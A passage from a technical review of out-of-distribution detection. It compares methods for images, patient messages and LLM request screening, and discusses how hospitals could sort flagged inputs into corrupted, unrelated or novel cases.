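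The comparison is unequal, as Oda acknowledges, because only the link change uses labels. The labels also nearly reveal the answer, since anyone who had them could count the images marked "other". The experiment is good evidence that labels separate novelty from a change of colour, but weaker evidence that two networks are needed to use them.

A new class also doesn't always raise the link change. Suppose half of the new batch shows collapsed lungs, labelled "other", and the rest resemble the old X-rays. If the features don't distinguish collapsed lungs from healthy ones, the input change is 0 and the link change is 0.31 bits. If the features distinguish them perfectly, the input change is 0.31 bits and the link change is 0, because the label adds no information beyond the features. The link change is therefore most useful for new diseases that an ordinary detector misses.

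### Why the classifier's predictions can't replace labels

It would be cheaper to use the classifier's own predictions as labels, but Oda shows that this fails even in principle. If g(X) is the prediction that a classifier computes from the input, then

I(Z; g(X) | X) = 0

The input determines the classifier's prediction, so the prediction adds no information about the batch once the input is known. If the classifier labels every collapsed lung "no finding", giving that prediction to the label network adds nothing that the image network couldn't compute from the image. In practice, predictions might still help the label network if the image network is poorly trained. The difference between their losses would then reflect the poor training, not a change in how images relate to labels.

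The argument applies only to labels computed from the same input. A laboratory result, a radiologist's reading or a second scan can provide information that the features lack, and Oda counts all of these as real labels.

### Following a changing stream without labels

Without labels, a detector can still adapt to changing inputs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* introduces DART, which follows the average features of ID and OOD inputs as weather, lighting or image quality changes:

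1. DART splits the first batch into two groups by their top softmax probability and averages the features of each. The more confident group gives the ID centre and the other gives the OOD centre.
2. It scores each later image by its distances to the two centres, o(x) = d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD). An image at distance 2 from the ID centre and 6 from the OOD centre scores 0.25.
3. It splits each new batch by this score, leaves out images that lie unusually far from their centre, and moves each centre a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
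4. It does this in several layers of the network and averages the scores. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the centres have changed places and swaps them back if so.

These group assignments are guesses too, but the argument about predictions doesn't rule them out, because DART looks for groups of inputs, not a change in the labels. On ImageNet, with the 15 standard corruptions at full severity, DART's average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the best of 19 other detectors. FPR@95 fell from 59% to 19%. The gain was small on ImageNet-O, whose outliers are the most like ordinary ImageNet photographs. DART's AUROC there was 0.67, and it accepted 69% of the outliers.

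DART assumes that each batch contains enough ID and OOD inputs, that the outliers resemble one another, and that the same corruption affects every input. The main tests used batches that were half OOD. In another test, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.70 when 90% of each batch was ID. Starting with five evenly mixed batches and moving the centres more slowly restored it to 0.96, and kept it at 0.89 with 99% ID. But a hospital could prepare those five batches only if it already had suitable outliers. Mixing five collections of outliers lowered the AUROC to 0.68.

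DART did worst when the ID images were severely corrupted and the outliers only mildly. Its AUROC was then about 0.003, so it ranked almost every pair of ID image and outlier the wrong way round. This could happen in a hospital if most X-rays of pneumonia came from a failing machine and those of collapsed lungs from a good one.

*TINS* (2026), which uses CLIP, also adapts to the stream. It keeps a buffer for its updates, which lowered its FPR@95 from about 14% to 10% when the source of the outliers changed over time. Neither TINS nor DART identifies the kind of input it has flagged. DART also treats blurred images of known classes as ID, so it would not alert the hospital to the blur.

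### Evidence from outside the image

Some questions that are hard to answer from the pixels are easy to answer by other means.

| Evidence | Corrupted input | Unrelated input | Novel related input |
|---|---|---|---|
| file header | can reveal a wrong view, but not blur | often settles it | no |
| X-ray of a test object | settles machine faults, but not patient movement | no | no |
| second sensor, such as a CT scanner | often settles it | often settles it | can settle it if someone recognises the disease |
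| radiologist's answer | usually settles it | settles it | often settles it |

Medical image files usually have a header that lists details such as the body part, the view and the machine. If the body part is "wrist", the chest classifier should not be used, however confident it is. An uploaded photograph of a cat would normally lack these details. But staff can fill in the header fields wrongly, and the fields contain nothing about a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

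Headers can also help explain an alarm about a whole batch. Roschewitz and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and they suggest adding such records to separate the two. But records reveal changes only in the details they include, and Koch and colleagues note that important patient characteristics are often missing.

A technician can check the machine by X-raying a test object of known shape. If the image is blurred, the machine is at fault, and other recent images from it are suspect. A sharp image shows that the machine works, but not that a particular patient kept still.

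A second sensor records the same anatomy differently. An odd shadow that appears in both an X-ray and a CT scan is probably in the patient, while the recording may have caused one that appears only in the X-ray. This comparison works best when the two recordings don't share a cause of error. For example, a patient who can't keep still may blur both. A CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation, which is a reason not to use one to check every flagged image.

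A radiologist can usually tell corrupted, unrelated and novel images apart at a glance, unless the image lacks the evidence, as with a very slight collapse. Because expert time is expensive, some methods use only a few labels. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a hierarchy of tests for when labels are limited, partly because alarms that use no labels are prone to false positives. *Time to Retrain?* warns that using one particular measure to choose which inputs to label can fail when the data or the model changes.

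In the earlier example of 1,000 images, about 52 flagged images remained after the hospital had identified the blurred and unrelated ones, and four of those 52 showed a new disease. A radiologist who read 20 of the 52 at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the four. The hospital could then add the confirmed cases to its examples. Fort and colleagues found that even one labelled image per new class helped greatly.

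However, reading only the flagged images can't reveal what the detector misses. It accepted the other six X-rays of the new disease along with about 902 ordinary ones. If the radiologist also read 50 of these accepted images at random, they would have only about a 29% chance of finding at least one of the six.

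## Do the three kinds carry over to text?

Suppose the hospital also has a classifier that sorts patients' messages by intent, meaning what the writer wants done. Its three intents are booking an appointment, cancelling one, and asking for a test result. A message full of misspelt words is a corrupted input, and a soup recipe pasted in by mistake is an unrelated one. A clear request for a copy of the patient's medical records is a novel related input.

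Corrupted text can look normal. A one-letter typo can turn "I can not come on Friday" into "I can now come on Friday", which means the opposite, and no detector could find the error from the sentence alone. Changing one pixel of an X-ray hardly ever has such an effect.

Messages in another language are harder to assign to one of the three kinds. A cancellation request in Hindi has a known intent, so it resembles an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine. But to a classifier trained only on English, it may be as unreadable as random letters. Multilingual models can also treat languages differently. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models narrow roles and checked which requests they accepted. One model, Mistral (24B), accepted 73% of on-topic requests in English but only 49% in Hindi.

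Researchers often test the detection of new intents by withholding some intents from training. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) calls the share they keep the known intent ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, a collection of 150 intents supplies 75 for training and leaves 75 to detect as new. New topics can share much of their vocabulary with known ones. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) gives the example of machine learning, which is harder to tell apart from theory than from music.

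### Background and meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features help determine the label, like "beautifully" in a review to be classified as positive or negative. Background features, like "movie" or "book", are unrelated to the label. A background shift changes the background features, and a semantic shift changes the semantic features, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

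Arora and colleagues leave unrelated inputs (texts meant for a different task) out of this scheme because users usually know what a system is for. The hospital can't rely on that if people paste in the wrong text.

They compared two detectors. One uses the top softmax probability of a classifier. The other uses a language model, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and computes the perplexity of a text with T words:

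o(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(word t | earlier words))

If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

The two detectors respond to different changes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "wonderful" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, "film" appears in half of both, and "novel" appears in 1% of both. If the two labels are equally common and the words are independent within each label, a review with "wonderful" and "film" has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 80% probability of being positive. Replacing "film" with "novel" makes the combination of words fifty times less probable, which lowers the language model's probability, but a perfect classifier's confidence stays at 80%.

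The results mostly followed this pattern. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests. In the last three rows, the familiar texts are sentence pairs from Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Familiar texts | Texts to detect | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| news on 5 topics | news on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
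| encyclopedia entries of 4 kinds | entries of 10 other kinds | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| film reviews | reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Multi-NLI | pairs from SNLI, a similar collection | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| Multi-NLI | pairs with a misspelt word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Multi-NLI | pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both tests with new classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of 12 tests with a change of background. Two tests are weak evidence that confidence is better for new classes. The models were also small by current standards, at about 110 million parameters each, and a larger classifier detected one change of background much better.

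Neither detector was much use on misspelt text, much like the earlier results on mild image corruption. The language model scored text with the added phrase as more familiar, because repetition is easy to predict. Density models of images share a similar weakness and give blank pictures a high density.

### Inputs that may not need flagging

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a text classifier, after training it on Multi-NLI. Scores based on its uncertainty had an FPR@95 above 0.95 on SNLI and above 0.92 on QNLI. Random guessing would give 0.95, so the scores hardly separated either dataset from Multi-NLI. Li and colleagues count this as another case where detectors treat uncertainty about an input's label as uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data.

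Whether the classifier should have rejected these inputs depends on the collection. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as Multi-NLI, but its texts come from other genres. When Arora and colleagues tested a different classifier trained on Multi-NLI, it was right on 80.4% of SNLI pairs, compared with 84.8% of Multi-NLI pairs. A perfect OOD detector would therefore discard mostly correct answers on SNLI, as it would with slightly blurred X-rays. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting a classifier to new backgrounds may be better than detecting them.

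QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question. "Contradiction" is not a sensible label for such a pair, so a classifier trained on Multi-NLI should not label these pairs at all. The QNLI result is therefore the clearer failure, although Arora and colleagues consider this kind of input rare in practice.

### Results with larger language models

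Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare two versions of a language model, one before and one after fine-tuning on familiar texts:

o(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

This is a likelihood ratio like the one for images, with the base model representing text in general. It corrects a bias towards short texts. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each word of a familiar 300-word post a probability of 1/10, and each word of an unrelated 20-word sentence 1/100. The whole post has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁹⁷ and the sentence about 2⁻¹³³, so the sentence looks far more familiar. If the base model gives the same words probabilities of 1/20 and 1/50, dividing its probability for each text by the fine-tuned model's gives 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the post and 2²⁰ for the sentence. The higher ratio correctly marks the sentence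 as less familiar.

The correction greatly improved detection of unrelated text. With posts from online discussion groups as the familiar texts, Llama 2 (7B) detected short film reviews with an AUROC of 0.008 using plain probability and 1.000 using the ratio. On CLINC150, a test with 150 known intents, the ratio reached 0.917 on requests outside those intents, and a larger Llama did no better. A 2021 Mahalanobis method that uses the intent labels reached 0.982. The ratio did better on new intents in two other collections, scoring above 0.99.

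On text messages, the ratio detected spam less well than plain probability, with AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.960 respectively. Zhang and colleagues point out that this spam contains many misspelt words, which break the assumption that outliers are normal language. A misspelt word is improbable under both models, so its low probability largely cancels out in the ratio. On a collection of emails, the ratio did better, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.721 for plain probability. As with images, the score that best detects garbled text is not the one that best detects fluent text on another subject.

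Unrelated questions are sometimes easier to detect from a model's answer than from the question itself. A model fine-tuned on mathematics, for example, may answer a question about power stations with needless arithmetic. When such a model received general questions, the ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.21 on two of three collections, well below chance. The ratio for the answer alone beat chance in every test, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.99 for the mathematics model and a legal one.

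A deployed system shows that intent detection still has far to go. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a small classifier for most messages and send the uncertain ones to Llama 3.1 (8B). The larger model receives the classifier's three best guesses and either picks one or answers "out of scope". To fine-tune it without real out-of-scope messages, they took messages with known intents, listed three wrong intents for each, and made "out of scope" the correct answer.

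The test used real messages covering 42 intents. When every message went to the larger model, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. About half of the flagged messages were really out of scope, both before and after fine-tuning.

Lei and colleagues found a larger gap between easy and hard cases. They tested 20 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models refused 88% of plainly off-topic exam questions, but 29% when the same questions resembled requests the model was meant to answer. The largest Qwen-3 refused 99% and 29%, respectively. The disguised questions are still off-topic, so they are not strictly new intents, but the results show how much a familiar appearance affects refusal.

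### Screening requests by how typical they are

Some classifiers screen requests before a language model answers them. Most learn from examples of harmful requests, so they may miss new kinds of harm. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, present a method, T3, that learns only from safe requests and flags whatever departs from them:

1. Three text encoders each turn a request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
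2. T3 draws a ball around every safe example, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe examples. It checks whether the new request falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. It draws a ball around the new request as well, large enough to reach the k-th nearest of the other requests in the test batch. It checks whether any safe examples lie inside, and what share of them do.
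4. The four measurements from each encoder give twelve numbers. A density model fitted to these numbers for safe requests flags unusual combinations.

According to the theory, if 30% of harmful requests lie outside the region that safe requests occupy, then with enough safe examples, that 30% will fall outside every ball. The other 70% will fall inside, where the balls can't distinguish them from safe requests. The remaining measurements can still show that harmful requests are more crowded than safe ones in some places, but the proofs apply to averages over many requests, not to individual requests.

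Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks, which cover toxic comments, hate speech, attacks on language models, harmful text in many languages, and harmless requests that look harmful. The table compares one version of T3 with PolyGuard, a model built to recognise harmful requests.

| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR@95 | PolyGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.783 |
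| violations of workplace policy | 0.998 | 0.4% | 0.420 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.801 |

The paper's FPR@95 figures are probably the share of harmful requests accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. The paper describes them as the share of safe requests flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones, but two of the results don't fit that description. One, 22.17%, matches 133 of the 600 harmful requests in that test, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. Another, 4.35%, matches 2 of 46 harmful requests, but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. If the figures do count harmful requests, the false-alarm rate is 5% for every method, and T3 reduces misses rather than false alarms, which the paper says it cuts by up to 40 times. Most flags would still be false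 alarms if harmful requests are rare, as with the hospital's X-ray detector.

T3's best results may also depend on testing many harmful requests together. Suppose k is 1 and a harmful request lies 5 units from the nearest safe example. If another harmful request in the batch is 2 units away, the ball around the first has a radius of 2 and contains no safe examples. If the rest of the batch is safe and its nearest member is 6 units away, the ball has a radius of 6 and contains at least one safe example, so the request looks more normal. In a separate test on four benchmarks, T3 had an FPR@95 of 21% to 35% without these batch comparisons and 0.1% to 1.6% with the full method. T3 could therefore be much worse at catching a single harmful request in a stream of ordinary ones than its results in the table.

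T3 may also be separating some harmful texts from the safe ones partly by style, since the safe examples are mostly instructions to language models, while several harmful collections consist of tweets or online comments. The comparison includes no harmless tweets, so it can't rule this out. The workplace test has the same weakness because its safe examples are general requests rather than harmless questions about the workplace.

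### Harmless but unusual, harmful but ordinary

T3 measures how unusual a request is, not how harmful it is. On their conference poster, Ganguly and colleagues criticise existing filters for raising false alarms on harmless but unusual requests. T3's design leads to the same false alarms if its safe examples include nothing similar. For example, it might flag a patient's message to the hospital for being in verse.

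The relevant benchmark, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that language models tend to refuse. The two versions of T3 separated these from harmful requests with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93. However, Ganguly and colleagues had fitted T3 to 3,500 harmless requests of the same type, so the requests in the benchmark were no longer unusual compared with the data T3 was fitted to. The result shows that T3 can separate unusual but harmless requests from harmful ones if examples of them are added to that data. It doesn't show that T3 can do this for kinds of harmless request it has no examples of.

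Harmful requests that look ordinary correspond to the X-ray of the collapsed lung. On BeaverTails and XSTest, even the better version of T3 reached only 0.73 and 0.68, below PolyGuard, which has the advantage of being built to recognise harm. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected responses in a collection where the two often differ by a few words, and every method scored close to 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the "safe" responses, many of which contained toxic text. Nearly all methods did very well when safe and other texts differed plainly in subject, such as mathematics and cooking.

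One test points the other way. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. But all 46 were reworded using the same method, so they may share a style that makes them easier to detect, especially when T3 compares them with one another.

Some unsafe requests differ from safe ones in a single detail. A patient who writes "Please send me my daughter's test results" may be making a routine request, but one who writes the same sentence about a neighbour is asking the hospital to break confidentiality. Any general text encoder would probably place the two sentences close together, and both are typical of what patients write. To tell them apart, a classifier needs the rule about who may see the results, and no collection of typical messages includes that rule.

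## What should a system do with each kind of input?

The right response to a flagged X-ray depends on why it was flagged. If the X-ray is blurred, a technician should take it again. If the file is a photograph of a cat, the system should reject it, and staff should look for the X-ray that belongs in its place. If the image is a clean X-ray of a collapsed lung, a radiologist should read it, and the engineers may later add a fourth class to the classifier. The table shows what happens when the system picks the wrong response.

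| | Record again | Reject as unrelated | Send to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | correct | the patient waits for a result that never comes | costs expert time, and the image may be unreadable |
| Unrelated | may expose a patient to radiation for nothing | correct | costs expert time |
| Novel related | adds radiation and delay, and the new image looks the same | the disease goes unnoticed | correct |

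Software can sometimes clean up a corrupted X-ray, so the patient doesn't need a second one. But a restoration network trained on ordinary X-rays may replace unfamiliar details, such as the thin line that marks a collapsed lung, with ordinary ones.

A system can mistake a disease for a bad scan. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) studied software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. At a health centre in Punjab, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. It may be impossible to get a better photograph of such an eye, and the patient needs to see a doctor about the cataract. The software's own quality check caught only 8% of the unreadable eyes.

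*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh et al., 2025) describes how a screening programme in southern India handles unreadable photographs. The programme uses a system called ARDA, which has screened more than 600,000 people. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye. If none is readable, they widen the pupil with drops, and they refer the patient if ARDA still can't grade an eye. In a sample of 4,537 photographs, ARDA classified 20.9% as ungradable, while expert graders classified 13.1% that way. ARDA's developers had chosen a strict quality threshold to give the diagnostic model better images, although this meant more retakes and referrals.

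### Checking in stages

A system that responds differently to each kind of input can run its checks in this order:

1. **Format and scope.** Is the file a frontal chest X-ray? If not, the system rejects it and tells the sender why.
2. **Quality.** Is the image sharp and properly exposed? If not, a technician repeats it, and a radiologist takes over if the repeat fails too.
3. **Novelty.** Does a readable chest X-ray look unlike the known classes? If so, it goes to a radiologist.
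4. **The classifier's own doubt.** If the image seems familiar but the classifier is likely to be wrong, it abstains, and a radiologist decides.

The order of the checks matters because each relies on the ones before it. A blur score means little for a photograph of a cat, and noise can hide the signs of a new disease. False alarms also add up. If three independent checks each stop 5% of ordinary X-rays, together they stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

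Scope checks are already useful in hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends heart scans to several AI models at the Montreal Heart Institute. In just under seven weeks, the software stopped 92 of 607 jobs before any model ran because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed. Staff see the reason when a model hasn't run. Some unsuitable images may still get through, since clinicians cited the wrong image series or the wrong side of the body in 19 of 140 negative ratings.

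When a file's description is missing or wrong, a scope check has to use the image itself. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* gives the example of a foot X-ray that a chest classifier labelled "No finding". Three of four detection scores flagged the image, and one flag was enough to reject it. Rejecting on any flag misses fewer out-of-scope images than using a single score, but it also rejects every valid image that any of the four scores flags by mistake.

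Evidence from astronomy supports keeping the last two stages separate. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the spectra of exploding stars and other short-lived objects. The classifier's uncertainty mostly flagged mistakes between known classes, while anomaly scores flagged new kinds of object that the classifier had labelled confidently. For example, the classifier assigned 10 of 11 blazars, which are bright galaxy cores, to a class of double stars, with an average confidence of 0.79.

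### What the flags contain

Suppose the hospital's detector receives 10,000 images: 9,600 ordinary X-rays, 250 corrupted ones, 100 unrelated images and 50 X-rays of new diseases. It flags 5% of the ordinary X-rays (480), 80% of the corrupted ones (200), 99% of the unrelated images (99) and 10% of the X-rays of new diseases (5). Only 5 of the 784 flagged images show a new disease, and the detector misses the other 45 X-rays of new diseases.

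The table shows how the result changes. The last two rows assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Change | Ordinary flagged | Corrupted flagged | Unrelated flagged | Novel flagged | Total flags | Novel accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 480 | 200 | 99 | 5 | 784 | 45 |
| twice as many novel X-rays | 480 | 200 | 99 | 10 | 789 | 90 |
| novel flag rate rises to 20% | 480 | 200 | 99 | 10 | 789 | 40 |
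| stricter: flag 10% of ordinary X-rays | 960 | 221 | 100 | 9 | 1,290 | 41 |
| looser: flag 1% of ordinary X-rays | 96 | 141 | 95 | 1 | 333 | 49 |

If new diseases become twice as common, the detector catches and misses twice as many cases of them, but the total number of flags hardly changes. The hospital could therefore miss an outbreak if it watched only that total. The stricter threshold adds 506 flags and finds four more cases of new diseases.

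Even if the earlier stages correctly identify the 299 flagged images that are corrupted or unrelated, a radiologist still has to read the other 485, of which five show a new disease. Among the accepted images, the share with a new disease is 0.49%, barely lower than the original 0.50%.

### Weighing the costs

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many unnecessary readings to accept to avoid missing one case of disease. Selective classification studies classifiers that may decline to answer, and *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) extends it to inputs from unknown classes. In that paper's setting, a blurred X-ray of pneumonia counts as familiar, so the system should decline to classify it only if its answer would probably be wrong.

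Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each possible outcome for their skin classifier. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer on a known condition or for accepting a rare condition as a known one, 0.5 for declining to classify a known condition, and 0 for a correct decision.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for any such costs. If correctly declining an OOD input costs nothing, the system should accept input x when

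r(x) + c_miss × [π / (1 − π)] × g(x) < c_decline

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's answer if x is familiar. When every wrong answer has a loss of 1, r(x) equals one minus the top probability, if the probabilities are accurate. The share of inputs that are OOD is π, and g(x) is how many times more probable x is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones. Multiplying g(x) by π / (1 − π) gives the odds that x is OOD. The left side combines the risk of a wrong answer with the risk of missing an OOD input, and the right side is the loss from declining a familiar input.

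Suppose the first two stages have removed every corrupted and unrelated image, leaving 9,600 ordinary X-rays and 50 that show new diseases, so π / (1 − π) is 1/192. The table uses Roy and colleagues' penalty of 0.5 for declining, and two penalties for missing a new disease.

| X-ray | Top probability | g(x) | Left side, miss costs 1 | Left side, miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical pneumonia | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
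| faint signs of several known classes | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| unusual shadow labelled pneumonia | 0.98 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The system accepts the typical pneumonia and declines the faint one in both cases. It declines the unusual shadow only when the penalty for a missed disease is 20. When the penalty is 1, declining the image isn't worthwhile because new diseases are so rare.

The top probability (the classifier's confidence) can't replace this rule on its own. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that confidence can lead to bad decisions when a class is missing from training. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain X-ray have a collapsed lung, 36% have pneumonia and 4% are healthy. A classifier trained only on pneumonia and healthy patients gives pneumonia a probability of 36/40,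 or 90%. For another X-ray, 55% of patients have pneumonia and the rest are healthy, so the classifier's confidence is only 55%. A confidence threshold that declines the first X-ray must also decline the second, although only the first is likely to show a disease missing from training.

Franc and colleagues also compared single scores with combinations on artificial data. Each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of outliers. One of three fixed scores couldn't meet these limits, and the other two had error rates of 15.7% and 14.3% on the accepted familiar inputs. Combining two scores with adjustable weights lowered the error rate to 13.3%.

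In practice, nobody knows g(x) for diseases the hospital hasn't met. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no method can learn the best rule for every possible case from familiar data alone. Their method, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled inputs collected while the classifier is in use. It trains a second network to distinguish these inputs from the training data, and treats images that are more common in use than in training as more suspicious.

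In experiments, POSCOD did better than existing detectors, but it would have little to learn from when a disease is rare. In the example above, X-rays like the one with the unusual shadow would be only about 2% more common in use than in training. A change in the patients' average age could easily produce a larger difference.

### Designs for wildlife photographs and driving

*COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, presents a detector for apps that identify species from photographs. The detector uses a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, to combine 19 measures into one score. The measures include confidence, distances to neighbouring training images and disagreement between two ways of classifying the same features.

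During training, the forest can learn to recognise four groups: correct answers, confident answers on known species that are far off, other wrong answers on known species, and outliers. The table shows the share of inputs that a classifier of 972 kinds of Norwegian vertebrate rejects when the threshold is set to reject 1% of correctly classified photographs.

| Input | COOD | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
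| pictures without organisms | 94.6% | 55.3% |
| Norwegian species other than vertebrates | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| vertebrates from outside Norway | 65.7% | 28.7% |
| known species, confident and far off | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| known species, other wrong answers | 36.3% | 35.3% |

COOD more than doubled the detection of related new species, but it still accepted about a third of them and most of the classifier's mistakes. These results may overstate its performance, because its forest was trained on other images from the outlier collections used to test it, a practice that inflated scores in Lee and Kang's tests.

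The categories let developers choose what an app does with the images it rejects. For a classifier with eight broad groups, such as plants and fungi, COOD rejected 26.6% of the wrong answers. Developers who would rather show users an uncertain answer could use the categories to lower this to 7.3%. Hogeweg and colleagues suggest that an app could also request a better photograph, although they mainly measured detection, not how accurately COOD sorts the rejected images.

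*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses one branch to detect new objects and another to detect changed conditions. The first looks for clusters of uncertain pixels, since a new object usually fills only part of the image. The second averages the network's features over the whole image and compares them with the training data. A car could then slow down for fog and steer around an unknown object.

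They tested the second branch on street scenes with three levels of artificial fog. The last column gives the average overlap between the regions a network marked, such as road and cars, and the true regions.

| Fog | AUROC | FPR@95 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0.678 | 84% | 75.8% |
| medium | 0.872 | 45% | 73.6% |
| thick | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5% |

Light fog was hard to detect but did little harm. Averaging pixel uncertainties over the whole image worked poorly, with AUROCs below 0.5 on most datasets, so a signal that works for detecting new objects can be useless for detecting changed conditions.

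Schmidt and colleagues tested the new-object branch mostly on example pictures, including ones of a frisbee and a bear. They also added fog to pictures of small obstacles on roads. In thick fog, the false-positive rate for obstacles rose from 26.1% to 40.8% with one network, but only from 16.8% to 17.6% with another. Depending on the network, a system may therefore need to give less weight to its new-object branch when the other branch detects fog.

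### Evidence from hospitals

There is little evidence on how well such designs work in everyday medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report of this kind for AI in eye care.

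In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a model that a cancer centre in Houston already used to outline the liver in CT scans. They used 500 routine scans and asked three readers which outlines needed major correction. The softmax score detected those outlines with AUROCs of only 0.64 on the centre's own scans and 0.60 on scans from elsewhere.

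The best detector compared the outlines drawn by five networks and measured how closely their surfaces agreed. It scored 0.97 and 1.00 and caught all 18 failures, though about four in five of its flags were false alarms. With so few failures, its true miss rate could be well above zero. Setting the threshold also required a reader to check 400 other scans, and the centre might have to repeat that work whenever it updates the model.

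Expert feedback can improve a detector while it is in use. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated such feedback on four medical benchmarks. Feedback on 5% of cases lowered the average FPR@95 from 72.6% to 60.3%, so the detector still accepted most of the outliers.

None of these studies measures how often a deployed system catches diseases it wasn't trained on, or whether patients do better when it sorts its flags by kind. Patients also have to be able to act on a referral. Duggal and colleagues reached by phone 28 of the 64 people referred in their study. Nine of them had followed the advice, and five of those nine had gone to facilities without eye care.
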